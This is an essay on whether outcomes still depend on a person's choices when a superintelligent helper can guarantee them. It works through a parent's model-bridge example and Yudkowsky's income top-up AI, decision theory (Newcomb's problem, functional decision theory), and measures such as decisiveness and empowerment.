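# Autonomy under superintelligent assistance: how far one's own choices determine outcomes

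## The question and the ideas it rests on

Personal autonomy means governing one's life by one's own choices and values. *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch, 2023) lists familiar threats to it: coercion, deception, the narrowing of a person's options and, more tentatively, some kinds of manipulation. These are easy to tell apart from help, but help raises a different worry. A capable enough helper can secure a good result whatever the person decides, and it is then unclear in what sense the person brought it about. The worry is greater with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. If such an AI were helping someone and could secure almost any result they wanted, how should one define the degree to which a result still depends on that person's decisions? And would that degree measure their autonomy?

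The difficulty already arises in family life. A boy has two weeks to build a model bridge for a school competition, and his mother has decided to make sure it holds. He measures, cuts and glues every evening. On the last night, while he sleeps, she presses on the bridge, finds two weak joints and glues them again. The next day the bridge carries ten kilograms and he wins a ribbon.

Judging by the hours and the glue, his decisions account for nearly all of the bridge. But suppose the mother would have repaired ten joints if ten had been weak, and would have built the bridge herself, in a passable imitation of his style, if he had left the wood in its bag. Then there would have been a bridge that carries ten kilograms whatever he did. Both descriptions are true, because the first is about what happened and the second is about what would have happened if he had chosen differently.

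### When the helper is a superintelligence

*Free to Optimize*, an essay on what help from a very powerful AI would do to human life, uses the same comparison with parents and finds it limited. It starts from the idea that people steer their own futures towards what they prefer, imperfectly but with some grasp of how their actions lead to consequences. A helper is a second agent who steers a person's future in roughly the direction that person was already trying to go. Human helpers still leave the person some of the steering, because they cannot find and use every connection between action and result that the person could have used. Even devoted parents cannot predict the future or manage a child in fine detail, since a mother might fall asleep or press on the wrong joint.

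A superintelligence need not leave that slack, and its ability to predict would also make its help less visible. The mother has to wait until there is a bridge to press on. An AI that could forecast the boy's work closely enough would know on the first evening that two joints were going to fail, and it could leave a slightly better tube of glue on the table. It would give almost no visible help, yet it would fully guarantee the result. So the amount of help a person receives is a poor guide to how much the result depended on them. One also has to know what the AI would have done if they had behaved differently.

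Timing also matters, because this help can come before the person decides. *Free to Optimize* mainly argues that if an AI reviews the alternatives and picks the outcome before the person can, the person no longer determines what happens.

The essay distinguishes this from a second danger, which is that people who believe they will reliably be rescued may stop using their own strength. A child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund still has plenty to do, but perhaps not enough reason to do it. The essay gives no figures for how often this happens, and it grants that plenty of help does not ruin every child. *Free to Optimize* rejects hiding the help as a solution to this second danger, because people can want to steer their own lives and not merely to believe that they do. If that is right, a survey of how much control people feel they have cannot establish how much they actually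 have.

### Outcome, decision, policy

An outcome is whatever feature of the later world is in question. It must be stated carefully, because a helper can secure an outcome under one description and leave it open under another. The mother has made certain that the bridge will carry ten kilograms, but she may have no view about whether it is an arch or a truss, and the boy still decides that.

A decision is the option a person takes from those open to them at a given time, and doing nothing counts as an option. The helper's policy is the rule for what the helper would do in response to each thing the person might do, including things the person never does. Including these untaken actions is the most important part of the definition. A reader commenting on *Free to Optimize* supports this by arguing that the AI's inner workings matter less to the person than how it would have acted had the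 person worked more or less hard. A follow-up comment adds that differences in outcome should be proportional to differences in what the person does.

Counterfactual dependence is how much the result would change if the person decided differently, accounting for how the helper would respond. A two-row table is enough to show this for the bridge.

| The boy's decision | Result with no helper | What the mother would do | Result with her help |
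|---|---|---|---|
| I work | Bridge breaks at six kilograms | Glue two joints again | Bridge carries ten kilograms |
| I do nothing | No bridge | Build the bridge overnight | Bridge carries ten kilograms |

The third column is the mother's policy. Without her, the boy's decision determines whether there is a weak bridge or none, but with her, a sound bridge appears whatever he decides. A policy that secures the same result regardless of what the person does is a guarantee.

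In symbols, let *d* be the decision, *h(d)* the help that the policy assigns to it, and *R* the result that the two produce together. Counterfactual dependence compares *R(work, h(work))* with *R(nothing, h(nothing))*. Under a guarantee, *R(d, h(d))* is the same for every *d*. One could instead hold the help fixed and compare *R(work, h(work))* with *R(nothing, h(work))*, where the second result is two dabs of glue and an unopened bag of wood. That comparison makes the boy's work seem decisive, but the mother's policy rules out the second case. The choice of comparison matters greatly when, for instance, an AI tops up someone's earnings to a million dollars.

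### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Did the result depend on the person's choice? How much of the result did the person produce? Was the person self-governing? Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

The boy produced most of his bridge, yet the existence of a sound bridge did not depend on him. Suppose a girl's father owns a workshop, and she gets a finished bridge if she says "yes, please" and no bridge if she says nothing. The result depends entirely on her choice, but she has made almost none of it. Her contribution share, the part of the actual result credited to her rather than to the helper, is close to zero. A child who builds a whole bridge alone because a parent has threatened to punish him has both dependence and a full contribution share, but he is still acting under coercion.

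Self-government, or autonomy, is the hardest of the three to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom. On the entry's general account, freedom concerns the ability to act without constraint and, on some views, having enough resources and power to make one's desires effective. Autonomy concerns whether the desires and values that move a person are independent and authentically theirs. Theories of autonomy therefore tend to require both competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, often defined as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. A superintelligent helper could greatly increase a person's power to get what they want without affecting the authenticity of those wants, so the increase in power alone does not show whether the person has more autonomy or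 only more of what they wanted.

Enoch divides the idea again, into sovereignty, which is having the final say, and non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments. A dieter who reaches for a dessert against his considered policy has the final say but acts against his commitments. If his son takes the plate away, the dieter's life fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the final say. Enoch thinks that even having both is not quite enough. A man who keeps kosher may pass over the bacon in a cafeteria because the owner has deliberately placed it below eye level. He could still have taken it, and leaving it fits his commitments, but it does so partly because of the owner's arrangement. Under the full ideal, the choice would fit his commitments because it was his. This case is close to that of the bridge. The important difference is that the cafeteria owner influences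 the decision itself, whereas the mother in the bridge case leaves her son's decisions alone and changes their consequences.

### Part author of a life

The most influential modern account of autonomy, and the most useful here, comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz describes the autonomous person as "part author of his own life". He says "part" because circumstances outside anyone's control shape every life deeply. Enoch, who adopts the phrase, contrasts the part author with someone who is merely the passive protagonist of the story.

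*Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) reports Raz as adding that such a life is marked out not only by its content but also by "what it might have been" and how it became what it is. The first phrase points towards counterfactual dependence, since it refers to lives the person did not lead. The second refers to the history of the life they did lead, including their own contribution to it. Raz was not writing about helpful machines, and the passage does not explain how to weigh the two against each other. But it does suggest that, on his view, a good life delivered complete would lack something, however well its contents suited the person living it.

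Raz names three conditions that make an autonomous life possible. A person needs appropriate mental abilities: rational competence, the ability to plan and some self-awareness. They need an adequate range of options. And they need independence, by which he means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

Raz says most about the options. They must include choices with long and pervasive consequences, such as friends or a career, as well as trivial ones. The man in a pit in Raz's example has only trivial choices, so his options are inadequate. The options must also be varied enough for people to exercise the capacities they have an innate drive to use, which include moving about, imagining and occupying the mind. And they must let a person choose more than how to protect the life they already have, unlike the options of Raz's hunted woman, who can think of nothing but staying alive. Burra explains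 that for Raz autonomy has value only when a person uses it for the good, so the absence of evil options does not diminish it in any morally important way. On this view, a helper that blocked only wicked projects would do no serious damage.

Other philosophers dispute that conclusion. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a chapter on this part of the book, calls the claim too strong. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that some people may need access to partly immoral options to have an adequate range, and that adequacy is a more demanding standard than most writers suppose.

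Independence is the condition most relevant to a helper, because it concerns the relation between agents. Two people may face the same choices, one because of natural conditions and the other because somebody deliberately interfered. On Burra's reading of Raz, deliberate interference always invades autonomy, while natural limits may not. It follows that a helper cannot defend manipulation by pointing out that every option remains, because manipulation can invade autonomy without removing any.

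The mother does not clearly violate independence. She has not threatened her son or exploited his weaknesses to change what he chooses. She has concealed something, which may count as deception, but she could tell him the whole plan and the result would still be guaranteed. The boy could therefore have adequate mental ability, options and independence in Raz's sense, even though none of his choices affected the result. One might reply that options that end the same way are not really different options. That reply has some force for a single result, but less when the options still differ in many other ways.

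### One decision or a whole life

Burra compares two senses in which Raz uses "autonomy". The first is a capacity, which a person has at a particular time if they have the abilities and circumstances needed to choose. The second is an achievement, which belongs to a life and is judged by how the person came to live it. Raz gives priority to the achievement because he thinks the capacity is valuable for the sake of exercising it. A helper could therefore leave someone's capacity for autonomy intact and still leave them with little autonomy achieved in their life.

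A person can be autonomous in general without being autonomous in every area of conduct. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an addicted smoker may be autonomous in general but helpless about cigarettes. Enoch applies the ideal of autonomy to careers, relationships and individual choices as well as to entire lives, and he treats it as a matter of degree at every scale.

A person's life as a whole can depend on her choices to a different degree than its parts do, so judging one decision or one guarantee is not enough to judge the whole life. Suppose an AI guarantees that a woman will end up with satisfying work, but leaves it to her whether she becomes a surveyor in Leeds or a cook in Lisbon. The broad result does not depend on her, but nearly everything within it does. Suppose instead that the AI makes each task she takes on succeed, but never influences which tasks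 she chooses. Then no single success depends on her effort, but the shape of her life still depends on her choices.

### Why determinism does not settle it

Someone may object that nobody's choices determine anything in the required sense. The New Atlantis' *How Can I Possibly Be Free?* (2010) gives the plainest version of the argument. Every event has a cause, and actions are events. An action's causes go back beyond the person to the things that made them what they are, and unalterable laws govern each step. If so, the boy's diligence was no more up to him than the weather, and it seems pointless to ask what his mother took away.

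The objection from determinism applies equally to both halves of the table. Even in a fully deterministic world, without the mother, work leads to a bridge that carries some weight and idleness leads to no bridge. With her, both lead to a bridge that carries ten kilograms. Determinism cannot explain this difference, because it holds in both cases. A choice can have causes and still affect the outcome, just as the answer on a calculator depends on which key someone presses, even though the pressing also had causes.

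*Free to Optimize* makes the point from the chooser's perspective. A speaker in its dialogue says "I am within physics", so a future that the person determines is also determined by physics. The past shapes the future through what people do now, not independently of it. Enoch reaches a compatible view by a different argument. A kind word from a colleague or the temperature of a cafeteria may help explain why someone resisted temptation, and there is no baseline at which people decide free of all influence. Since every decision has causes, having them cannot be what makes a decision defective.

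This does not refute the determinist about free will. The New Atlantis describes freedom as having an important hand in shaping one's life, through actions that originate with oneself and deflect the course of events. A determinist can accept that actions deflect events and still deny that anyone originates them in the sense that blame or praise may require. Counterfactual dependence concerns only how far actions deflect events. It can be large or small in a deterministic world, and a helper can change it. A helper who guarantees that a particular bridge gets built makes up the shortfall when a boy stops working, whereas the laws of physics are not directed at any particular bridge and do not compensate in this way.

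## An AI that tops up your income: when a result stops depending on you

In his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in which a helper makes up a shortfall in someone's money before it appears. The essay describes two dangers, and this example illustrates the one he finds more philosophically interesting, in which the helper settles the outcome first. The danger exists even if the person knows nothing about the help.

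### A gift of $250

An AI studies a woman's mind and circumstances and forecasts that she will earn $999,750 without help. To ensure she has at least $1,000,000, it gives her $250. She then earns $999,750, as she would have without the gift, and ends up with exactly $1,000,000. How much of this did she achieve through her own efforts?

Yudkowsky presents the answer as an argument between two views. On what could be called the contribution view, she made 99.975% of the money and the AI added 0.025%. The dependence view starts from what would have happened if she had done nothing. The AI would have forecast zero earnings and given her $1,000,000. On this view, she was going to have a million dollars whatever she did, so her attempt to steer her own finances was an illusion.

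The arithmetic on both sides is sound. The AI subtracts her forecast earnings from $1,000,000 and pays her the difference, so every extra dollar she is going to earn reduces the gift by a dollar. This applies to her because her forecast earnings are just under $1,000,000. The guarantee is for "at least" that amount, so if she were going to earn $1,200,000, the AI would add nothing, and the last $200,000 would depend on her in the ordinary way.

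In the dialogue, the opponent of the dependence view tries to show how odd it is by describing another AI. This one also wants her to have at least a million dollars, but it simply gives her $1,000,000 and leaves her to earn whatever she earns. The opponent doubts that anyone could seriously think it interferes less with her life than the AI that gave her $250. The defender does think so, because every dollar she earns now adds a dollar to her total. The opponent then imagines an AI that gives her the same $1,000,000 because it wants her to have exactly $1,999,750. The defender agrees that the result again doesn't depend on her, since this is a top-up AI with a higher target.

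The table gives her total in each case. The column for idling assumes that the AI foresees it.

| Case | She works | She idles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Top-up AI, target $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Flat-gift AI, $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
| Top-up AI, target $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $0 |

The flat gift is four thousand times larger than $250, yet it leaves the difference between working and idling the same as with no AI. Yudkowsky writes that the flat-gift AI "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less."

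The last two rows are harder to accept. If she works, both AIs give her the same million and she finishes with the same total, so even a complete record of her life would not show which AI she had. The AIs differ only in what they would have paid if she had been going to idle, which is $1,000,000 for one and $1,999,750 for the other.

Opponents of the dependence view find it alarming that a well-meaning AI would then have to worry about the result, its own actions, and the exact reasoning behind those actions. Defenders reply that how a result comes about matters for some goals and not for others. Someone trying to cure cancer should not care who finds the cure or how. But a person who would rather earn a million than be given it already cares how she gets it, and an AI that wants to help her has to respect that preference, even though it is inconvenient.

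In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord raised a related doubt, asking whether Yudkowsky thought someone could be in the same brain state in two situations but have more fun in one of them. Yudkowsky replied that by "fun" he meant what is valuable in a life, and that this can differ between identical brain states, for instance if the girl someone loves is a real person in one case and an unconscious puppet in the other. This example is easier to accept than that of the two AIs, because a puppet and a person differ in what they are and what goes on inside them, while the two AIs differ only in a rule whose other branch never runs. Someone could reasonably accept that loving a puppet makes a life go worse and still doubt that an unused branch does. That doubt is about value, not counterfactual dependence, which by definition takes the unused branch into account.

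### Two ways to suppose that she idles

The contribution view has another argument that does not rely on shares. The AI gave her $250 and left. If she now stopped working, she would have $250 instead of $1 million, so the million does depend on her.

The defender of the dependence view supposes instead that if she had been going to idle, the AI would have foreseen it and given her a million. Both claims are correct, because her total depends on her conduct and on the AI's forecast of it. With the original top-up AI, these can combine in four ways.

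| | AI forecasts work and pays $250 | AI forecasts idling and pays $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| She works | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| She idles | $250 | $1,000,000 |

An act-level counterfactual keeps the gift fixed and changes only what she does afterwards. In the table, this means moving down a column, from $1,000,000 to $250. A policy-level counterfactual changes her decision rule, the settled way of choosing on which the AI bases its forecast. This means moving from the top left cell to the bottom right, where the amount is still $1,000,000. In the other two cells, the AI's forecast is wrong.

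One good reason to prefer the policy-level reading for the question about dependence is that the act-level reading leaves out any help that arrives before the decision, however closely the AI fitted that help to the decision. Working adds $999,750 in either column, and it adds the same amount when there is no AI, when the AI makes a flat gift, and when the AI with the higher target has already paid. On the act-level reading, the answer is therefore the same for all four cases in the earlier table. That reading is still the right comparison for a woman who has $250 in hand and wants to know what will happen if she stops work today.

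The problem arises even when the forecast is imperfect. Suppose the AI forecasts only "work" or "idle" and is right with probability *q*, whichever she does. On average, working then leaves her better off than idling by 2(1 − *q*) × $999,750. If the AI guesses by tossing a coin, *q* is one half and the whole $999,750 depends on her. At 90% accuracy $199,950 does, and at 99% only $19,995. This answers the opponent in the dialogue, who thinks it arbitrary to object to a gift from an AI that predicted the outcome in detail but not to the same gift from one that predicted it roughly. An AI with a rough forecast cannot match its payment closely to her conduct, so more of the result depends on her.

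### Newcomb's problem

In the dialogue, the defender of the dependence view justifies the policy-level reading by saying that he "one-boxes" on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

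Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. The agent can't now change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty, so the agent should take both. Agents who reason this way are easy to predict, and they usually find the opaque box empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a rival theory. Their agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would be best, given that the predictor has an accurate model of the same procedure. Two working calculators both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Likewise, the agent expects a competent prediction to match whatever she chooses. She takes only the opaque box, because a 99% chance that it is full gives her an expected $990,000, while taking both boxes,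 with a 99% chance that the opaque one is empty, gives her an expected $11,000.

The woman with the $250 can see what the AI paid her, so her case is closer to the version of the puzzle in which both boxes are transparent. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the box whose contents depend on the prediction, even when the agent can see that it is full, because agents who follow that rule are the ones who find it full.

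MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show exactly where the theories part. Let *D* be the act and *D̃* the decision rule that produces it, and let *do* mean fixing a variable from outside while leaving its own causes alone. A causal decision theorist works out the expected value of the result *U* after setting the act, given what she has observed:

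E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), observations]

A policy-level theorist sets the rule and does not take the observation as given:

E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)]

The woman has to imagine having a different rule and also let the gift vary. If she changes only the rule and treats the $250 as a known fact, she still ends up with $250 when she idles.

The two theories lead to different choices in the case of the top-up AI. Suppose she dislikes work but would gladly do it for $999,750. On the causal theory, she should take the $250 and work. On the functional theory, she should idle, because she gets a million dollars either way. If she were the kind of person who refuses to work, an accurate AI would have foreseen that and paid her the whole sum.

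Before the forecast, though, the two theories agree. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist who knew about the transparent boxes in advance would bind herself to take only one, since at that stage the promise causes the box to be full. Similarly, while the AI is still studying the recipient of the gift, any lasting change in her willingness to work will cause a change in what it pays. Both theories therefore imply at this stage that, below a million dollars, her wealth does not depend on how she lives.

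### What if she would stop work on receiving $250?

So far the AI has forecast whether she will work. But she may decide only after she sees the gift, and can then make the forecast wrong. Suppose she works if she receives a million and idles if she receives less. Then no gift brings her total to exactly $1,000,000. A gift of $250 leaves her with only $250 because she idles, and a gift of a million leaves her with $1,999,750 because she works.

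MacDermott and colleagues discuss the same problem in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent could make every prediction false by resolving to take one box if and only if the million is missing. Some philosophers forbid such rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, rather than what the agent ends up doing. With this change, the top-up AI pays $250 only if it forecasts that she would keep working after receiving $250.

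The repair makes the example coherent, but it also shows that the AI does not fully control her total. If the AI's goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000, it will give the stubborn woman $1,000,000, and she will earn nearly that much again. Her total therefore depends on her rule for responding to gifts. The AI's policy guarantees exactly $1,000,000 only if she does not choose her conduct in response to the size of the gift. Yudkowsky's example assumes this, since the woman in it earns what she ordinarily would have earned.

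### The trouble with supposing a different output

Functional decision theory requires reasoning about what would happen if a procedure gave a different output for the same input. But a procedure's output for a given input is logically necessary, just as 6,288 + 1,048 must equal 7,336, so this means reasoning about an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They say that how to discover what depends on a procedure's output, using observation and experiment, is perhaps the largest open problem in the theory's study. In its defence, they note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions, and that ordinary people cope quite well when others are predicting them.

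The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the paper for a journal that rejected it, later argued in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there are no good models for supposing impossible propositions. If the supposition works as it does in mathematical proofs, then anything follows from a false mathematical claim. If the agent's procedure in fact takes one box, then supposing that it takes two would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million, and that it holds a round square. In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) likewise calls the theory deeply indeterminate.

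Schwarz also objects to the advice. Suppose a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. Under the theory, he should refuse, because people who are known to refuse rarely face blackmail. But he is already facing it, and Schwarz thinks he can no longer choose to escape the blackmailer's attention. Similarly, the woman with the $250 can no longer receive the gift of a million. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

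These objections do not seriously threaten the dependence view, because it does not need functional decision theory. The view is about how much depends on her under the AI's policy, which one can work out without deciding what she ought to do with $250 in her hand. It also does not require supposing anything impossible, since a woman could prefer idleness and an AI could make a forecast about her. Schwarz himself asks why Yudkowsky and Soares do not use the supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false.

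MacDermott and colleagues formalize this alternative. Their "updateless" causal theory evaluates the effects of setting the agent's decision rule, using only ordinary physical causes. An agent who follows it takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem. The researchers also describe an experiment that could supply the facts required to apply the theory, in which people are randomly assigned decision rules and the results are recorded. For the top-up AI, the experiment would give some people a lasting taste for idleness before the forecast and measure how much the AI paid them. Such a trial would be hard to run, but it is logically possible.

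The physical account fails in one kind of case. In the twin version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate. Physically changing one agent's rule doesn't change the other's, so an agent following the updateless causal theory defects, whereas one following functional decision theory cooperates. The same problem would arise with a helpful AI if it predicted the woman's behavior by watching a duplicate that had no causal connection to her. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI uses knowledge of her own mind and environment, so her disposition is one of the causes of the prediction.

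The policy-level reading still has a problem. One reader of *Free to Optimize* observed that supposing a different present also requires supposing a different past, which conflicts with known facts, in this case the $250. Philosophers call this kind of supposition "backtracking". Schwarz regards it as a legitimate but less natural way to hear the words "if she were to idle", especially when the predictor is less reliable. Someone might also object that this reading varies her character, formed over many years, and not a choice she makes today. That objection is fair for a single afternoon's work, but it is weaker over a whole life, because a person's choices help form the dispositions that an AI would read.

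### An AI that waits and watches

The difficulty about prediction comes entirely from the order of events. Suppose the AI instead waits until the end of the year, looks at the woman's accounts and tops her income up to $1,000,000. If she earns $999,750 it pays $250, and if she earns nothing it pays $1,000,000. Her idleness now causes the larger payment, with no predictor and no backtracking. On both the act-level and policy-level readings, working rather than idling makes no difference to her total. This matches a general result in Yudkowsky and Soares, that the decision theories give the same answer whenever everything correlated with an act is an effect of it.

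The mother who waits until the last night to inspect her son's bridge is a helper of this kind. So a person can reject one-boxing, and every other claim in functional decision theory, and still accept that a top-up can make effort irrelevant to the total. In this version, the only part of the contribution view that still holds is its claim about shares, since the woman whose income is topped up did earn 99.975% of the money.

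The case also shows that the result in the original story depends heavily on the AI leaving after it hands over the $250. If it stayed and was ready to pay again, stopping work would not leave her with $250, even on the act-level reading.

### Replies from the essay's readers

Several readers of *Free to Optimize* tried to remove the puzzle or restate it. One proposal, to look at the AI's responses instead of its inner workings, is an improvement. The opponent in the dialogue had complained that the dependence view would accept a gift of $250 from an AI that could give no more, but object to the same gift from a more powerful one. The two AIs differ in what they would have done if the woman had not worked. The weaker one would have left her with $250, and the stronger one would have given her a million. The objection is therefore to how the stronger AI responds, not to its inner workings.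 Two AIs with different algorithms but the same responses leave her exactly the same amount to decide.

The algorithm still matters as evidence of how the AI would have responded to a choice that a person did not make, because nobody can observe that response. Yudkowsky's defender of the dependence view notes that an AI would be unlikely to choose exactly $250 unless it was calculating her shortfall. A round million gives no such clue. To tell the flat-gift AI from the AI with the higher target, someone would have to compare its payments to many people. The flat-gift AI pays everyone the same, whereas a top-up AI pays a dollar less for each dollar that the recipient earns.

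The follow-up proposal, that results should vary in proportion to conduct, addresses a problem that comparing working with idling can miss. If an AI brings her total up to a million provided that she works for at least ten minutes, and otherwise pays nothing, then working gives her $1,000,000 and idling gives her nothing. That difference is larger than it was with no AI, yet nothing she does after the tenth minute changes her total unless she earns more than a million. An AI that pays half of any shortfall below a million is much less restrictive. It leaves her with $999,875 if she works and $500,000 if she idles, and each dollar she earns still adds fifty cents.

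Requiring results to be proportional to what a person does makes more sense for effort than for choice. A person can accept a marriage proposal with one word, and the large consequences do not reduce her control over her life. In the income example, she decides how hard to work, so proportionality is a sensible addition to the test. It would be a poor general rule, and quantifying it raises further problems about which alternatives to compare.

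Another reader defended the contribution view, arguing that we should measure the AI's help by asking how much she would have made without it. She would have made $999,750, so it helped by $250. This correctly measures what the AI added to the life she actually led, but leaves out what it would have added to other lives she could have led. If she had been going to earn exactly $1,000,000 herself, the AI would have paid nothing and its measured effect would have been zero, even though she would still have ended up with $1,000,000 if she had idled.

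The remaining reply is that effort still matters. If she pursues wealth, the AI gives her a pittance and she earns her riches herself, whereas if she does nothing, the AI gives her a fortune and she lives in idleness. She alone decides which of these very different lives she leads. The reader added that a person who does not care how she became rich is unlikely to care much how an AI decided what to give her.

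He is right that the table records only money. But if the result includes how she got the money, then "rich through work" depends by definition on whether she works, and no guarantee could reduce that dependence. A more careful reply would leave out the work itself and count its other effects. She may become good at something, make friends at the office, or build a shop that people like to visit. The top-up AI cancels none of these, and by removing the threat of poverty it may leave her freer to decide whether she wants them. How much she has lost therefore depends on why she was working. The AI has made her effort pointless if she was working only for the money, but if she wanted the shop, whether it gets built is still up to her.

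## Formulas for how much of a result is a person's doing

The woman whose income an AI tops up to $1,000,000 earned 99.975% of the money herself, but her total would have been the same if she had not worked. These facts are better treated as answers to two questions: whether her total depended on what she did (counterfactual dependence) and how much of it she contributed (contribution share). *Free to Optimize* instead presents them as rival answers to one question, how far she lived by her own strength. Political theorists, mathematicians and computer scientists have written formulas for both dependence and share. These formulas often give different results for the same case, commonly because some account for how the helper would respond to what the person does, while others hold the help fixed.

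### Success, luck and decisiveness

Brian Barry, a political theorist, proposed a simple measure of dependence in "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980). Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Luck is the probability that someone gets what they want without trying, and decisiveness is the increase in that probability if they try. Success, the probability of getting the result when they do try, is the sum of the two. So decisiveness is success minus luck:

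decisiveness = P(result if you try) − P(result if you do not try)

Suppose the woman wants more than $1,500,000. Under the flat-gift AI, which gives her $1,000,000 whatever she earns, she ends with $1,999,750 if she works and $1,000,000 if she doesn't. Her success is 1, her luck is 0 and her decisiveness is 1. Under the top-up AI, she ends with $1,000,000 whether or not she works, so she misses the target and her decisiveness is 0. If she wants only "at least $1,000,000", she gets it under both AIs whether or not she works. Her luck is then 1 and her decisiveness 0 under both, so the measure no longer distinguishes them.

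With no AI, her decisiveness for a million is also 0, because she earns only $999,750 even if she works. A decisiveness of 0 can mean that a result is out of reach or already certain, and one has to look at luck to know which.

Since the answer changes with the target, someone defending a helper could pick a target that makes it look harmless. When the outcome is money, adding up decisiveness over every possible target prevents this. Under the flat-gift AI, decisiveness is 1 for each target above $1,000,000 up to $1,999,750 and 0 everywhere else, so the sum is $999,750, exactly the difference that working makes to her total. Under the top-up AI, decisiveness is 0 at every target, so the sum is 0. The sum also works when the top-up AI's forecasts are sometimes wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, working raises her chance of reaching any target between $250 and $1,999,750 by 10 percentage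 points. The sum is then a tenth of that $1,999,500 range, or $199,950, which is the average amount that depends on her.

The sum does not show where on the scale her work makes a difference. It is the same with no AI as with the flat gift, but with no AI her work determines whether she can pay the rent, while with the gift it determines whether she has one million or nearly two. There is also no obvious way to add up over targets that do not lie on a scale, such as careers or marriages.

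Barry's word "luck" covers whatever would have happened without a person's effort, including what another agent does on purpose. The political scientist Keith Dowding uses the word in this sense when he calls capitalists "systematically lucky" because they get the policies they want without having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that a regular match between a group's interests and the results is no accident, and that the label hides the political choices behind it. Their objection also applies to the woman with the top-up AI, since her luck is 1 because an agent has adopted a policy of making it 1.

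They also point out that capitalists constrain politicians simply by carrying on business, without trying to influence anyone. A formula that subtracts the result of not trying from the result of trying leaves out this kind of influence. A helper that read people's wishes would give them similar influence, since results would follow what they wanted before they tried to get it.

Barry distinguished decisiveness from power. On his definition, a person has more power the more opposition they can overcome and still be decisive. Lukes and Haglund illustrate the difference with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

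Writers on voting have often confused success, which is getting the result one voted for, with decisiveness, which is casting the deciding vote. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) traces the confusion to a formula. If every pattern of votes is equally likely, a voter's chance of success is one half plus half their chance of being decisive, which makes the two look like the same quantity on different scales. But the paper proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only under that assumption, and an AI that always backs the same person violates it. That person gets their way every time even if they have no influence over the AI, whereas someone with no influence over a fair-minded committee gets their way half the time. A long record of getting what one wants is therefore poor evidence that one's own choices decided the outcomes.

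### Empowerment

Barry's measure needs a target, but the one Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment* (2005) does not. It was meant to measure how much control any agent has, whether a bacterium or a person. They drew partly on the board game Othello, in which players improved once they began to count how many moves each position left open to them. But counting moves is too crude, because different moves can lead to the same place.

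Their solution comes from the theory of communication. They treat an agent's actions as a message sent into the world, and what the agent's sensors later register as the message received. The mutual information between the two, *I(A; S)*, is the number of bits that the later reading *S* carries about the actions *A*. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways *p(a)* in which the agent might choose its actions:

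empowerment = max over *p(a)* of *I(A; S)*

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. It is zero when nothing the agent does affects what it senses.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that when chance plays no part, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events. Suppose the woman can either work or idle, and her sensor is her bank balance at the end of the year. The flat-gift AI leaves two possible balances, so her empowerment is 1 bit. The top-up AI leaves only one, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If she could choose among a thousand levels of earnings below a million dollars, she would have about 10 bits under the flat-gift AI and still 0 under the top-up AI.

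Empowerment depends heavily on the choice of sensor. Klyubin and colleagues discuss turning a page with the left hand or the right. An observer who looks only at which page is open can't tell the two actions apart, but the reader feels which hand moved. Similarly, if the woman's sensor registers how tired she is as well as her balance, she has 1 bit of empowerment even under the top-up AI. Empowerment therefore has the same weakness as counting "rich through work" as a result.

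Empowerment in bits also reflects how many distinct outcomes she can choose between, not how much they differ. An AI that left her a dollar better off for a year's work would leave her with 1 bit, the same as the flat-gift AI. Uncertainty can also reduce her empowerment without changing the average effect of her choice. If the top-up AI forecasts her conduct by tossing a coin, working still adds $999,750 on average, but her empowerment is only half a bit, because half the time she ends with exactly $1,000,000, and she could have that balance whether or not she worked. If the forecasts are 90% accurate, her empowerment is a tenth of a bit, and at 99% it is a hundredth.

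All these figures treat the AI's policy as part of the channel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this explicitly, by averaging over the AI's actions according to its policy. When the AI pays in advance, based on a forecast of what the woman will do, the calculation must also start from her decision rule rather than her later act. If it starts after the AI has paid her $250 and left, it gives her a full bit, because she can still end the year with $1,000,000 or $250.

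### Control over things nobody wants

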